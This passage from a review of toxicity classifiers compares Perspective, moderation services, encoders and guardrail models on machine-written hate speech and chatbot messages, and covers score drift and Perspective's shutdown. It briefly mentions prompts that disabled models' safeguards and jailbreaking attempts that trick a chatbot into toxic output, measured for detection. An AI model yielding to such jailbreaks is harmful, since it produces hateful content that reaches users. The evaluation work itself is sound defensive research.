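They also tried training methods that penalise a classifier for relying on cues that work in only part of the training data. None clearly helped when they chose the settings using Civil Comments alone. When they chose the settings using a sample of the GPT-3 remarks, the best F1 reached 0.22, compared with 0.14 for standard training.

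More recent results are mixed. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, often using prompts that disabled the models' safeguards. People labelled 7,838 of the texts, 46% as hateful. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the eight classifiers tested, with scores on human-written posts from Measuring Hate Speech for comparison.

| Classifier | Human posts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
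|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.632 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | 0.558 | 0.773 | 0.613 |
| RoBERTa trained on Dynabench posts | 0.660 | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| RoBERTa trained on several tweet datasets | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.824 |

Most of the classifiers were better at recognising machine-written hate speech than the human posts, probably because the prompts were direct requests for negative statements about a group and produced blunt text. The invented remarks in the earlier GPT-3 test rarely had such obvious targets. A classifier's performance on machine-written text therefore depends heavily on the prompt used to generate it.

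Perspective scored lower on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's largely because of false alarms. It classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Swearing appeared in 17% of the harmless GPT-3.5 texts and 53% of the harmless GPT-4 ones, often as emphasis in a compliment. Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers lose effectiveness on newer language models. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, especially as Perspective also scored only 0.715 on text from OPT, an older model. Both GPT models are now old, so the test is a poor guide to how often Perspective would make the same errors on text from current chatbots.

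### Messages that people send to chatbots

People also write differently to a chatbot than to one another. They ask questions and give instructions, and a polite request for a demeaning joke may contain no insult. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. About 7.1% were toxic, and roughly a quarter of those were "jailbreaking" attempts, which use seemingly harmless text to trick a chatbot into producing toxic content.

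At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective found 2.7% of the toxic messages with a precision of 90.9%, which is about 10 toxic messages and one false alarm in a test set of this size. Jailbreaking attempts explain little of this failure, since Perspective would have found less than 4% of the toxic messages even without those attempts. HateBERT found 77.3% of the toxic messages, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic, a lower precision than flagging messages at random would give.

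Perspective's scores were more informative than its recall suggests. To reduce labelling work, Lin and colleagues treated every message that scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic messages. In the main collection, it removed 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages. If the trial is a fair guide, about 18% of the remaining 2,931 were toxic. Perspective could therefore find nearly all toxic messages at a very low threshold, but with more than four false positives for every true positive.

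Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on different datasets and tested each version on the chatbot messages. All figures are percentages.

| RoBERTa trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
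| Six datasets pooled | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

RoBERTa did far better after training on ConvAbuse, a set of about 5,000 chatbot messages, than after training on any other dataset, some of them ten times as large. Training on six pooled datasets, including ConvAbuse, gave a lower F1 than training on ConvAbuse alone. Giving RoBERTa the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message raised F1 by only 0.5 points, which is within the variation between runs.

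Chatbot developers now have filters made for this purpose, most of them large text-generating models. They screen for many kinds of harmful requests and replies, including some that are not rude. The performance of these larger models still depends on their training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter filter whose F1 on ToxicChat messages was 83.7% after training on ToxicChat and 69% to 70% after training on either of two other collections of chatbot prompts.

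Encoders remain competitive for this task. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer encoder with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 labelled conversations. It averaged an F1 of 82.9% on public tests, compared with 82.1% for a text-generating filter that has three times as many parameters and writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The encoder needed about a hundredth of the computing. Na also trained one language model with and without written reasoning, and both versions scored about 81.4%. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares an even smaller encoder, with 0.3 billion parameters, to filters with 7 to 27 billion.

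A filter with a high F1 score on these tests can still be impractical. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, ModernBERT caught only 44.8% of harmful ones, though the reasoning filter caught just 10.1%. If 1% of a chatbot's messages were harmful, about 69% of the messages ModernBERT flagged at this threshold would be harmless.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw regularly retrained Perspective, which helped it keep up with changing slang and altered insults. One altered insult that it missed in 2017 was detected a year later. But users could not choose which version scored their text, and Jigsaw did not announce every update, so two studies could get different scores for identical sentences.

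*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. The number of sentences in the top quarter of the scoring range fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

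They then rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that compares models on many tasks. HELM had been adding models for only about six months, and each model had kept the toxicity scores it received when it was added. Rescoring changed the share of text rated toxic for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Small changes could move a model many places in the ranking because many models had similar scores. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

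Changes to Perspective also affected comparisons between methods for making language models less toxic. For one method published only months earlier, rescoring the same text lowered the average highest score per prompt from 33.2% to 23.6%. Researchers often copied the scores of older methods from previous papers and ran Perspective only on their own model's output. If Perspective had become more lenient since then, the new method would look better even if it had not reduced toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison at the same time and publishing the text with the scoring date. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts each time to check whether Perspective has changed.

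The problem extends to other tests of Perspective. HateCheck tested it in 2020, ToxicChat in 2023 and HateBench in 2025, and nobody outside Jigsaw can tell how much the model changed in between. Perspective also tends to rate German text as more toxic than text in other languages, according to *Toxic Bias* by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, so a difference that a study finds between German and English speakers could come from the classifier.

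### Closure and replacement

Perspective will run until 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to the progress of AI, lower demand for a separate toxicity tool and its own move to new challenges. It is not offering users direct help moving to another service.

After the closure, researchers will no longer be able to rescore old text, which was the main remedy for Perspective's changing scores. Hartmann and colleagues therefore scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026. For 5.9 million texts, they released the identifier, scores and scoring date, but not the text itself. The release preserves one late version of Perspective as a fixed reference for old results. Researchers can't use it to recover the versions behind earlier studies or to score new text.

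For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or models with public weights and clearly named versions. Researchers who use a large language model as the judge should publish its settings and instructions. Their ten requirements for a successor include reporting accuracy separately for each language, accepting the surrounding conversation as input, and keeping the tool independent of the systems it evaluates.

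Hartmann and colleagues assess the main alternatives but do not count how many users have moved to each. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Its models were trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so they inherit much of Perspective's definition of toxicity, and they cover seven languages compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name, so scores could drift again. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two filters with public weights, let users write their own definition of harmful text. Results can then depend on both the definition's wording and the model, so researchers have to record both.
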